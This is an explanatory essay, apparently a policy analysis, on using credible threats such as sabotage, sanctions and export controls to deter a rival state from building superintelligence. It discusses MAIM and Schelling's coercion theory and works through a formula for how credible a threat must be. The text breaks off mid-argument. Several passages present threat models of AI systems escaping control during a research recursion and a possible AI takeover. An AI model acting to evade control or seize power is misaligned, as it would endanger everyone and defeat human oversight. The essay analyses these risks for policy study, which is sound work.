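# Using credible threats to shape a rival state's intentions in AI development

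## Background: deterrence and the contest over advanced AI

Deterrence in AI development is the use of threats to persuade a rival state not to build the most dangerous kinds of AI. Strategists usually have the United States and China in mind. Suppose officials in one country learn that an AI developer in the other is about to hand its research over to AI systems, which will then design their own successors without human researchers. The officials may conclude that within a year or two the rival will be too strong to resist, or that it will lose control of what it has built. They cannot order the project to stop, but they can threaten sabotage, sanctions, an attack on data centres or retaliation elsewhere, and hope the other government decides the project is not worth the consequences. The open questions are which threats would be credible and whether they would work.

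### Deterrence and related terms

*Deterrence* is persuading another party not to start an action, by threatening punishment or by making failure likely. The United States used deterrence when it promised to fight if the Soviet Union attacked West Germany. *Compellence*, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, is using a threat to make another party stop or reverse an action it has already begun. In 1962, President Kennedy used a naval blockade and the prospect of an air attack to compel the Soviet Union to remove missiles it had already placed in Cuba.

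A threat is deterrence if it reaches Washington the week before the company hands its research over to AI, and compellence if it arrives a week later. The target can comply with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and no one has to know why. Complying with a compellent threat means visibly switching something off and losing money and face. Because AI is taking over research gradually, the two sides may disagree about which kind of threat has been made.

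*Coercion*, which includes both deterrence and compellence, leaves the choice with the target. A mugger who demands a wallet at knifepoint uses coercion, while one who knocks the victim down and takes it uses *brute force*. Unlike threats, export controls on AI chips limit what a rival can do rather than what it wants to do.

Threats can also be divided into denial and punishment. *Denial* is a threat to make the unwanted action fail. A bank vault works this way, as did the NATO divisions stationed in West Germany to halt a Soviet advance. *Punishment* is a threat to inflict harm in response to the action, whether or not it succeeds, such as a prison sentence for bank robbery. American missiles aimed at Soviet cities would not have stopped Soviet tanks, but they could have made conquering Germany ruinous for the Soviet Union. In the AI case, a threat to spoil the rival's project is denial,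 and a threat to cut off its trade is punishment.

The state that runs an AI project can use the same tools to protect it. Karl Mueller classifies the ways to avert an attack on such a project in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks. The state can harden or hide its facilities (denial), threaten to retaliate (punishment), or reassure and reward the would-be attacker. A crisis over AI would therefore probably involve two attempts at deterrence at once, with a rival trying to deter the project and its owner trying to deter an attack.

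### Mutual assured destruction

From the 1960s onwards, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise nuclear attack. This ability, called a *secure second strike*, depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find or destroy in time, above all submarines at sea. When both sides have it, a state that strikes first will also be destroyed, a condition known as *mutual assured destruction* (MAD). MAD is deterrence by punishment, since neither side could stop the other's missiles. The two governments even agreed to remain vulnerable by restricting missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, because a state with a working shield might think it could attack and survive.

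### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier AI project, which builds the most capable models of its day, needs very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house and cool them, and power plants to supply electricity. The chips carry out *training*, the process in which a model learns from data. Training produces a set of numbers called the *model weights*, and anyone who copies them has the model. The project also needs staff, who bring the code and much unwritten know-how.

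Some parts of an AI project are easy to see. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that satellite images readily reveal even undeclared data centres. Power plants are no easier to hide, and advanced chips depend on a concentrated supply chain centred on Taiwan, so governments can track some of the shipments. All of these can also be physically attacked. Model weights and code, however, do not show up in photographs, copies can be kept in several places, and outsiders need spies, hackers or a cooperative insider to get at them. Staff are partly visible, since a government can often find out who works on a project without learning what they have achieved.

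Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. This helps to explain why discussions of threats often return to data centres. Satellite images can show a data centre's building and cooling equipment, but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to run automated research.

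### Why a state might fear a rival's project

*Superintelligence* is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it does not exist yet. The route to it that worries strategists most is *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human researchers, each generation designing the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

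The first state to develop advanced AI might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or retaliate effectively. Against a nuclear power, that would require escaping mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI that locates submarines or mobile launchers, or makes missile defence work, any of which would weaken the rival's second strike.

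James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a successful disarming strike is unlikely. Such a strike would be immensely complex and nobody could test it under real conditions, while the defender could respond with decoys, randomised movements, systems cut off from outside networks and other ways of delivering a warhead. His objection is strong, because an attacker who misses a single submarine may lose several cities. Mueller points out in the same volume, however, that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so the fear that a rival is about to escape retaliation could prompt an attack even if that fear is mistaken.

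States also have reason to fear a rival's failure. If a rival's researchers start a recursion and lose control of the resulting systems, the damage could spread beyond its borders, possibly to everyone. A failed nuclear programme, by contrast, leaves neighbouring states safer. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people run a recursion at full speed. This is a judgement rather than a measurement. They argue that present safeguards are only partly reliable and that nobody can test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without running the risk that the test is meant to study.

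Competition could make governments accept that risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who believe the alternative is defeat might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk in an AI project. A rival state therefore has a motive to intervene whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

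### The United States and China in late 2026

American companies lead in advanced AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model capabilities with a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months. Chinese laboratories face pressures including export controls and a crackdown on *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

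The race looks much closer when the gap is expressed as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's 2026 AI Index had found a 2.7% gap between the top US and Chinese models. Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%.

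These numbers can all be right, because a small percentage difference in scores may represent many months of work when the best models all score near the top of a test. Months are the more useful unit for a government that wants to know when its rival will reach a dangerous threshold. The gap also varies by skill. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The gap in cyber skill bears directly on threats, since hacking is one of the main ways to sabotage a project.

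The lag would not necessarily stay the same if one side stopped. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to take from them. How much less is uncertain, but an American government under threat would need to estimate it before judging what it would lose by giving way.

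The two countries also differ as targets. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. Washington would therefore have many more companies to watch than Beijing, though only some of the Chinese companies could afford a project on the largest scale.

The handover of research to AI systems is already partly under way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the American company Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is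 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times once the calculation includes other companies' models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could not reach a firmer conclusion even with interviews and internal data. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with much worse access, and might decide to attack because of it.

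Forecasts have shortened as a result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

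METR's estimate was the forecasters' largest source of evidence, and from it they infer that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% under even the most aggressive of their models. Because the forecast moved so far on evidence from one company, it may well move again. The shift is not confined to one group, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, but notes that there are many sceptics.

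If the shorter forecasts are right, a government that means to threaten a rival has only months to notice the project, deliver the threat and let the other side respond. The state that is behind could also turn to theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model weights. A government that expects to copy a project has less reason to wreck it.

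### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in this contest is *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), introduced in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals will respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Because they consider such sabotage relatively easy, they argue that no state can count on finishing the project, and that states which understand this will hold back. In their view, MAIM describes the position the AI powers are already in, and they add advice on how to keep it stable. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threat is mostly one of denial. A nuclear power can retaliate after it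 has been hit, whereas a state that relies on MAIM must recognise the dangerous project and disable it before it succeeds.

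## Limiting capabilities and shaping intentions

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend different tools for different opponents. Superpowers can constrain each other's *intent* by threatening sabotage. Terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors, are "less predictable", so governments should limit their *capabilities* by tracking high-end AI chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into publicly available AI systems.

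A threat works only on someone who weighs consequences and has something to lose. The American and Chinese governments have cities, economies and data centres in known locations. A terrorist cell may have none of these, and its members may even welcome retaliation. Threats are more likely to work on pariah states, because their rulers usually want to stay in power and their enemies know where to find them. Another reason to keep dangerous models from both terrorists and pariah states is that threats can't reverse the release once somebody publishes the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen.

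Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that anyone could keep advanced AI from a superpower. They argue that closing every route for espionage could take years and would mean removing the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Modest barriers may be enough to stop a terrorist group, which cannot build its own chip factories, but a superpower would probably find a way around them.

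US export controls try to limit China's capabilities too, so American policy does not follow this division. Hendrycks and colleagues do not follow it strictly either, since their example of smuggling is chips bought under license in Singapore that end up in China.

### Singer's formula and Schelling's distinction

The idea that danger has two components is much older than AI. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer, writing about Cold War disarmament, expressed it as a formula, which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, identifies as the apparent source of a rule that defence analysts still use:

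Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because Singer multiplies capability by intent, the perceived threat falls to zero if either does. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy American cities, but the United States does not fear them because it sees no intent. Singer hoped to reduce capability by transferring weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough points out that intent disappeared instead, when the Soviet Union fell. The warheads stayed in Russia, though, and Western governments began to worry about them again after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A government can change its plans much faster than it can build or dismantle an arsenal, which takes years.

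The formula is only a way of thinking, because intent has no unit of measurement. It can also mislead by treating capability and intent as independent. A state may form a plan only after it acquires the means to carry it out. For example, a government that had never considered dominating its rivals might start to if its companies were suddenly two years ahead.

Schelling looks at the same choice from the attacker's side in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force succeeds when the attacker uses it to overcome the enemy's strength. Coercion exploits the enemy's wants and fears, and works best when the attacker can keep the violence in reserve. Coercion can also win the enemy's cooperation, which brute force cannot. Schelling gives the example of police using a painful hold to take a man to jail, who walks there himself because the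 pain stops when he complies. In the AI case, bombs can wreck a data centre, but they cannot make a government admit inspectors or stop its researchers from starting again elsewhere.

The two approaches also need different measures of success. Schelling observes that a prison meant to confine criminals succeeds by locking up many of them, while one meant to deter crime succeeds when few people need locking up. Similarly, a government that limits a rival's AI capabilities can count the chips that did not arrive, while one that relies on threats hopes to see no attacks and no dangerous project. If it sees neither, it may never learn whether the threat worked or the rival never planned such a project.

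Coercion also requires someone who can comply. Schelling compares a threat of damage to a driver forcing his way through an intersection, trusting that others will brake to protect their cars. This fails against a vehicle with nobody in it. Similarly, threats against a government are useful only while it controls its AI project, because officials cannot give in if they cannot switch the system off.

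### Wants, beliefs and plans

A state's "intention" can mean what it wants, believes or plans. Suppose a government wants to be safe from a stronger rival. It believes that superintelligence would make it safe, that its engineers could control the system and that the rival will otherwise build it first. It therefore plans to begin an intelligence recursion next spring.

A threat of sabotage acts on a government's plan to build superintelligence by adding one belief, that a rival will wreck the project. Officials may want security as much as before and may still think that superintelligence would provide it, but they postpone the project because it no longer looks worthwhile. Persuasion also leaves the desire for security in place, but it changes beliefs about AI itself. If the government's own scientists convince it that nobody could control the later stages of a recursion, it may drop the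 plan without any threat.

A government that holds back only because of a threat will return to its plan if it finds a way to protect the project or decides that the threat will no longer be carried out. It needs less monitoring if it holds back because it considers the technology uncontrollable, at least until new research changes its mind.

Scholars of international relations often use "intentions" to mean only plans. Sebastian Rosato, in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. He warns that goals are a poor guide to intentions, since a state that wants only security may pursue it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) likewise separates a state's foreign policy plans from its motives for holding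 them. The claim that mutual sabotage constrains intent makes most sense if intent means plans, since two superpowers could want dominance as much as ever and still not try for it.

The threatener's intentions matter too. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling notes that military capability is not enough to convince others that a country would fight abroad at great cost, which also "requires projecting intentions". A state that hopes to change a rival's plan must therefore convince the rival that it intends to carry out its threat.

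### Chip export controls

Export controls on AI chips are the main attempt to limit a rival's AI capabilities, and American policy on them has changed direction more than once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the policy from 2022, when the Biden administration began requiring licences to send certain advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. In January 2026 the government began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

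The policy tightened again in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent restricted chips in data centres outside China, so BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, announced a rule to stop customers from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres have needed a licence since 19 November to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers.

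Evidence on the effects is thin. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures appear in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That is more than a typical large nuclear reactor produces, so the earlier controls leaked badly. It has also tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule. These delays and cancellations are early signs of commercial disruption, but they do not show that Chinese AI has slowed. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training their models at home and running the finished models in overseas data centres.

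Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months, but this does not show how much chip restrictions have slowed Chinese laboratories. American companies also have more money and started earlier, and no one can observe what the Chinese laboratories would have achieved with unrestricted access to chips.

Beijing set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these controls, so the controls did not create China's drive to make its own chips. But they give Chinese companies that cannot count on buying or renting Nvidia chips a stronger reason to buy Chinese ones, even if they are worse, and those orders help to pay for better ones. The controls may therefore reduce China's capabilities now but increase those it will have in ten years. An American official might reasonably accept that tradeoff if advanced AI is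 only a year or two away, but it looks much worse if advanced AI is further off.

The controls limit China's capabilities but give it no reason to change its plans for AI, because the BIS announcement names nothing that Beijing could do to have them lifted. The rule does coerce the owners of data centres, who according to AIAIAI.FYI have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access. A data centre owner in Malaysia can choose between Chinese customers and American chips, while a laboratory in Beijing simply loses its computing power. Schelling noticed the same pattern in the bombing of London in 1940. The bombs might have frightened individual Londoners into changing their behaviour, but to Churchill they were a cause of inefficiency that made people late for work.

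Controls can also become coercive if a government offers to trade them for concessions. The November rule came in the same week as Trump's planned visit to China, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response. Chinese leaders could easily have taken the rule as pressure before the talks. The same article describes an administration divided over chip sales, which would make it harder for Beijing to work out what concession, if any, Washington wanted.

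Using export controls early leaves Washington with less to threaten later. It can threaten to cut off chips only while China is still receiving them. Once it has imposed a restriction unconditionally, that restriction gives it leverage only if it is willing to offer relief in return for restraint.

### Secret sabotage and attacks that carry a warning

Sabotage can limit capability without affecting intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe covert attacks that degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly, and compare them to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps hide such attacks. If the victims blame bad luck or a mistake in their own code, they have lost time and money but have no new reason to hold back. They will probably fix what they take to be the fault and try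 again.

War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a podcast transcript from the US Army War College, explains why secret sabotage is not coercion. Coercion, unlike brute force, requires communication, because nobody can be deterred from an act without knowing which act is meant. Secret sabotage might still alter a rival's plans by accident. Engineers who see repeated failures may conclude that their approach is a dead end and abandon it. But that belief would be the result of deception, and would last only until somebody discovered the cause of the failures.

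In their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that leave few signs of intrusion. These two recommendations are in tension. A government could try to follow both by announcing that it will disrupt any intelligence recursion and then acting quietly when it finds one. The rival would understand the general danger, but it would not know whether a particular failure was a response to something it had done, so it could not learn which activities to stop.

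An open attack can both destroy equipment and deliver a warning. Schelling's example is the American bombardment of Vera Cruz in 1847, during the war with Mexico. It forced the city to surrender and showed the Mexican government what could happen to Mexico City, which the Americans later captured and traded for everything they wanted from the war. An attack on a data centre's power supply might delay a training run by several months and persuade the rival government not to resume it. The delay would limit the state's capability, while the decision not to resume would reflect a change in its intentions, and either could happen without the other.

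The choice of target depends on which effect planners want. If they want to delay the rival, they should hit whatever takes longest to replace. If they want to change its mind, a smaller attack may work better, provided that the rival understands what it must stop and still has a great deal to lose. Military organisations may find this second approach unnatural. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, observes that the word "coercion" sounds to many officers like blackmail, and that few of them see killing and dying as just a form of communication. A commander who judges an attack only by the damage it does could destroy the things the rival would have complied to protect.

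### Can states know each other's intentions?

Some scholars think that any policy aimed at a rival's intentions depends on knowing what they are, and that governments cannot know this. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to what it intends. In a later policy brief, he explains that only a handful of people know a great power's plans for using force, and that they have reasons to mislead everyone else. An aggressor may want to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to discourage attack.

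Rosato does not think indirect evidence solves the problem. Shared ideology did not prevent the First World War, in which, by his count, Germany fought four other liberal great powers. Past conduct is informative only if the same leader has the same goals in the same circumstances. He also doubts that states can reliably signal peaceful plans. Even a correct judgement can go out of date when a new leader takes office or a new technology appears. This problem is especially serious with AI, because a government with no plan for an intelligence recursion in January might have one by June if its companies make unexpected progress.

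If Rosato is right, a prudent state should watch what its rival can do and prepare for the worst. His 2021 book extends the argument to cases that supposedly involved trust, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement, and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He finds that even these states mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. Other specialists, including Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, have argued with him over the issue.

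In practice, leaders judge intentions all the time. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. She compared three explanations of how observers judge intentions: by costly actions such as invasions and withdrawals, by military forces, or by selective attention to whatever fits their beliefs and jobs. The evidence best fitted the third. Political leaders relied on their existing theories and personal impressions, while intelligence agencies relied on weapons counts.

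Private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev helped transform Reagan's view of Soviet intentions. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same substantial Soviet concessions but did not change his mind. In the 1930s, Neville Chamberlain and other British officials repeatedly cited Adolf Hitler's private assurances as evidence of what he would do.

Yarhi-Milo did not set out to test whether these judgements were correct, so her findings do not refute Rosato. If anything, Chamberlain's confidence in Hitler supports Rosato. But the same archives also contain evidence against the advice to watch capabilities instead. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs, who inferred German intentions largely from the pace of rearmament, estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but the war began in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo also found that American analysts reasoned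 in a circle about the Soviet Union, using assumptions about its intentions to predict its future forces and then inferring its intentions from those predictions.

Rosato's objection weakens the case for trust more than the case for threats. A speed limit can deter speeding even though the police don't know drivers' plans, because the penalty depends on how people drive. Similarly, a government can threaten to respond to a particular act without knowing whether its rival plans to commit it. But the government must be able to recognise the act when it happens, and satellite images alone may not be enough for that.

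A state that makes threats still has to make some judgment about its rival's mind. Schelling says that exploiting the power to hurt requires knowing what an adversary treasures and what frightens him. But Rosato thinks a state's goals are hard to discover. Historians still disagree about whether Imperial Germany sought security or domination, even with the archives open. A government that misjudges what its rival values could make a threat that is clear but far too weak.

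### Does denial work on intentions or capabilities?

The main threat in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is denial, which seems to undermine the distinction between limiting a rival's capabilities and shaping its intentions. If sabotage takes away the rival's ability to finish its AI project, then a threat of sabotage might seem to be a capability limit that has not yet been imposed, and talk of shaping intentions might add nothing.

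A threat of sabotage can change a government's intentions before any sabotage reduces its capabilities. Suppose a project would cost $100 billion, success would be worth $300 billion to the government, and officials put the chance of success at 50%. The expected value is $150 billion, which exceeds the cost, so they go ahead. If a rival's threat convinces them that the chance is only 20%, the expected value falls to $60 billion and they do not. The government still has its data centres, can use them for other purposes, and could start the project tomorrow. If it ignores the threat and the rival carries out the sabotage, the government loses equipment or time whether or not it still wants the project.

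A threat of denial depends heavily on physical capabilities. If the rival moves its project somewhere saboteurs cannot reach, the threat can no longer be carried out. If the project is within reach and deterrence fails, an attack may still stop it, which punishment usually cannot do.

Denial shapes a rival's plans only if the rival can avoid sabotage by holding back. Officials who expect an attack on their data centres whatever they do have no reason to stop, and may decide to finish the project before the attack comes.

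## What makes a threat credible and sufficient

Governments often ignore threats they understand. They may think the other side is bluffing, or consider the goal worth the risk. In *Understanding Deterrence* (2018), Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, reviews decades of research and finds that the success of deterrence depends mainly on how strongly the target wants to act, how clearly the defender explains what it wants to prevent and how it will respond, and whether the target believes the defender is able and willing to carry out that response.

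The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence altogether, has turned this research into a checklist. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), deterrence requires that:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatener can monitor the red line.
3. The threatener can communicate the red line clearly.
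4. The rival believes the threatener is capable of carrying out the threat.
5. The rival believes the threatener is willing to carry it out.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival expects to gain.
7. The rival's decisions respond to costs and benefits.

A *red line* is the act that triggers the threatened response. It is hard to draw in AI because machines take over research gradually. A threat is credible when the target believes that the state making it has both the *capability* to carry it out, meaning the technical means, and the *will* to do so despite the harm to itself. A secret weapon therefore does not deter, while a bluff can work if the target believes it.

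The checklist does not include assurance, the promise that a state that complies will not suffer anyway. The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows Schelling in treating it as a requirement too.

### How likely the attack must seem

An inequality makes the sixth condition more precise. Suppose a state must choose between stopping its AI project and pressing on. It will stop if

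S > (1 − p)G − p(K + C)

S is the state's payoff from stopping. G is its gain if the project succeeds, net of the project's cost. K is the investment it would lose in an attack but keep if it stopped, such as data centres that could serve ordinary customers instead. C is any added punishment, such as sanctions or strikes on other targets. p is the state's own estimate of the probability that its rival will carry out the threat and thereby end the project.

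The right-hand side is the expected value of pressing on. With probability 1 − p the state gets G, and with probability p it loses K and suffers C as well. For simplicity, the formula assumes that only sabotage can make the project fail and that punishment comes only with a successful attack. Solving for p gives the level of belief at which the state stops:

p > (G − S) / (G + K + C)

As an illustration, suppose success is worth 100, the investment is 10 and stopping is worth 0. If the rival threatens only denial, C is 0 and the state stops if p is above 100/110, or about 0.91. If the rival also threatens a punishment of 90, the threshold falls to 100/200, or 0.5.

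Denial alone needs such a high probability of working because the state would lose much less from failure than it would gain from success. It risks 10 to gain 100, so even a one-in-ten chance of success is worth taking. A threat of denial that would work nine times out of ten is therefore not quite enough to deter it.

The requirement is stricter than it looks because p combines the rival's will and capability. A state that is 95% sure its rival will attack must also be about 96% sure that the attack would end the project, since 0.95 × 0.96 is roughly 0.91. With the punishment of 90, being 71% sure of each is enough.

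The prize could also be much larger than 100, since success might bring a decisive strategic advantage. If G is 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, denial alone works only if p is above 0.99, and even with the punishment of 90 the threshold is 0.91. The punishment would have to rise to 990 to bring the threshold back to 0.5. This is why Lonergan doubts that any threat could stop states from developing a capability they all believe would bring an enormous advantage.

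Governments may overestimate what they would gain from superintelligence. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI can bring only limited dominance as long as rivals keep a secure second-strike capability. A government that accepts this has less to gain from superintelligence, so a weaker threat may be enough to deter it.

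The investment at risk may also be small. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) objects that halting an AI programme is about as bad for a state as suffering the attack, because it loses the programme either way. If this is right, K is close to zero and the threshold for denial alone becomes 100/100, so the state would stop only if it were certain of failure.

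Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a threat can be useful even if the rival continues its project. The rival has to spend money protecting the project, and if the threat targets especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival may choose safer ones. This is a reasonable answer, but it defends a more modest aim than stopping the project. It also suggests that Rehman and colleagues overstate their case, since a state that gives up one method can keep most of its programme.

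A threatener might try to solve the problem by threatening a harsher punishment. In the example, raising the punishment from 90 to 190 lowers the threshold for p from 0.5 to 0.33. But a harsher punishment usually invites harsher retaliation, so the rival may doubt that the threatener will carry it out. If the rival's estimate of p falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the larger threat fails even though the smaller one would have worked.

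The United States ran into this difficulty in 1954, when it announced that it would answer even minor aggression against its allies with nuclear war. In the introduction to a book on commitments to go to war, Reiter (2025) recounts how Schelling and others objected that the policy left Washington to choose between suicide and surrender. An enemy who expected Washington to choose surrender had little reason to fear the threat.

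### Leaders who may not respond to costs

The inequality describes a government that weighs costs and benefits. The seventh condition requires only that costs affect what the government does, not that it be perfectly rational. Mazarr cites Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990 as states that threats could hardly influence. Japanese leaders thought the alternative to war was national ruin, which amounts to a very low S, and persuaded themselves that they could beat the United States. Such wishful thinking lowers p, because a leader who has already decided to act will find reasons to think that the attack won't come.

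Risk aversion can deter a government even when the formula predicts that it will continue. Suppose a government puts p at 0.85 and faces no added punishment. In the example, continuing is worth 15 − 8.5, or 6.5, but many leaders would still refuse an 85% chance of wrecking an expensive national project. MIRI sees this risk aversion as a point in favour of deterrence, although it also warns that fear of losing the race could make leaders more reckless than usual.

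American AI companies make many of the decisions, and MIRI suggests that a worried government might let them continue for fear that intervening would ruin its best chance of winning. A threat addressed to the White House therefore has to frighten officials enough that they restrain companies whose managers have their own hopes and investors.

### Is the threatener capable?

A state that threatens denial must convince its rival that sabotage would end the project, not just interrupt it. MIRI doubts that anyone can do this. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. A rival that loses only three months to sabotage may still collect nearly all of G.

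A three-month delay could still matter if the two sides are only a few months apart, because the leader might lose its advantage. MIRI's objection is therefore stronger against a threat meant to stop superintelligence altogether than against one meant to prevent a single state from building it alone.

Experts disagree about how feasible physical attacks are. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that the AI chip supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, counters that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Destroying a handful of enormous data centres could be enough if the rival's project depends on them,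 but a project that can continue at hundreds of smaller sites is much safer from attack.

The owner can also make its project harder to stop. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. This lowers the rival's chance of ending the project, and hence p in the inequality. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that for mutual threats of sabotage to work, security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

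Proving that a secret capability exists can destroy it. Wilner, Babb and Davis (2021), in *Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence*, interviewed officials and researchers about using AI to detect and deter smugglers, hackers and hostile states. One interviewee observed that nuclear deterrence worked because everyone knew what a nuclear explosion looked like. Another worried about "educating the adversary". A state that reveals how it got into a rival's computers lets the rival shut it out, but if it reveals nothing, the rival may not believe it has access. Missiles are easier to demonstrate, because a state can test one without making the others useless.

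### Showing will by tying hands or sinking costs

A state's willingness to carry out a threat is hardest to show when doing so would also hurt that state. Suppose that a state would suffer 60 units of harm from retaliation if it attacked a rival's AI project, and 40 if it let the project continue. It would rather do nothing, and the rival can work that out.

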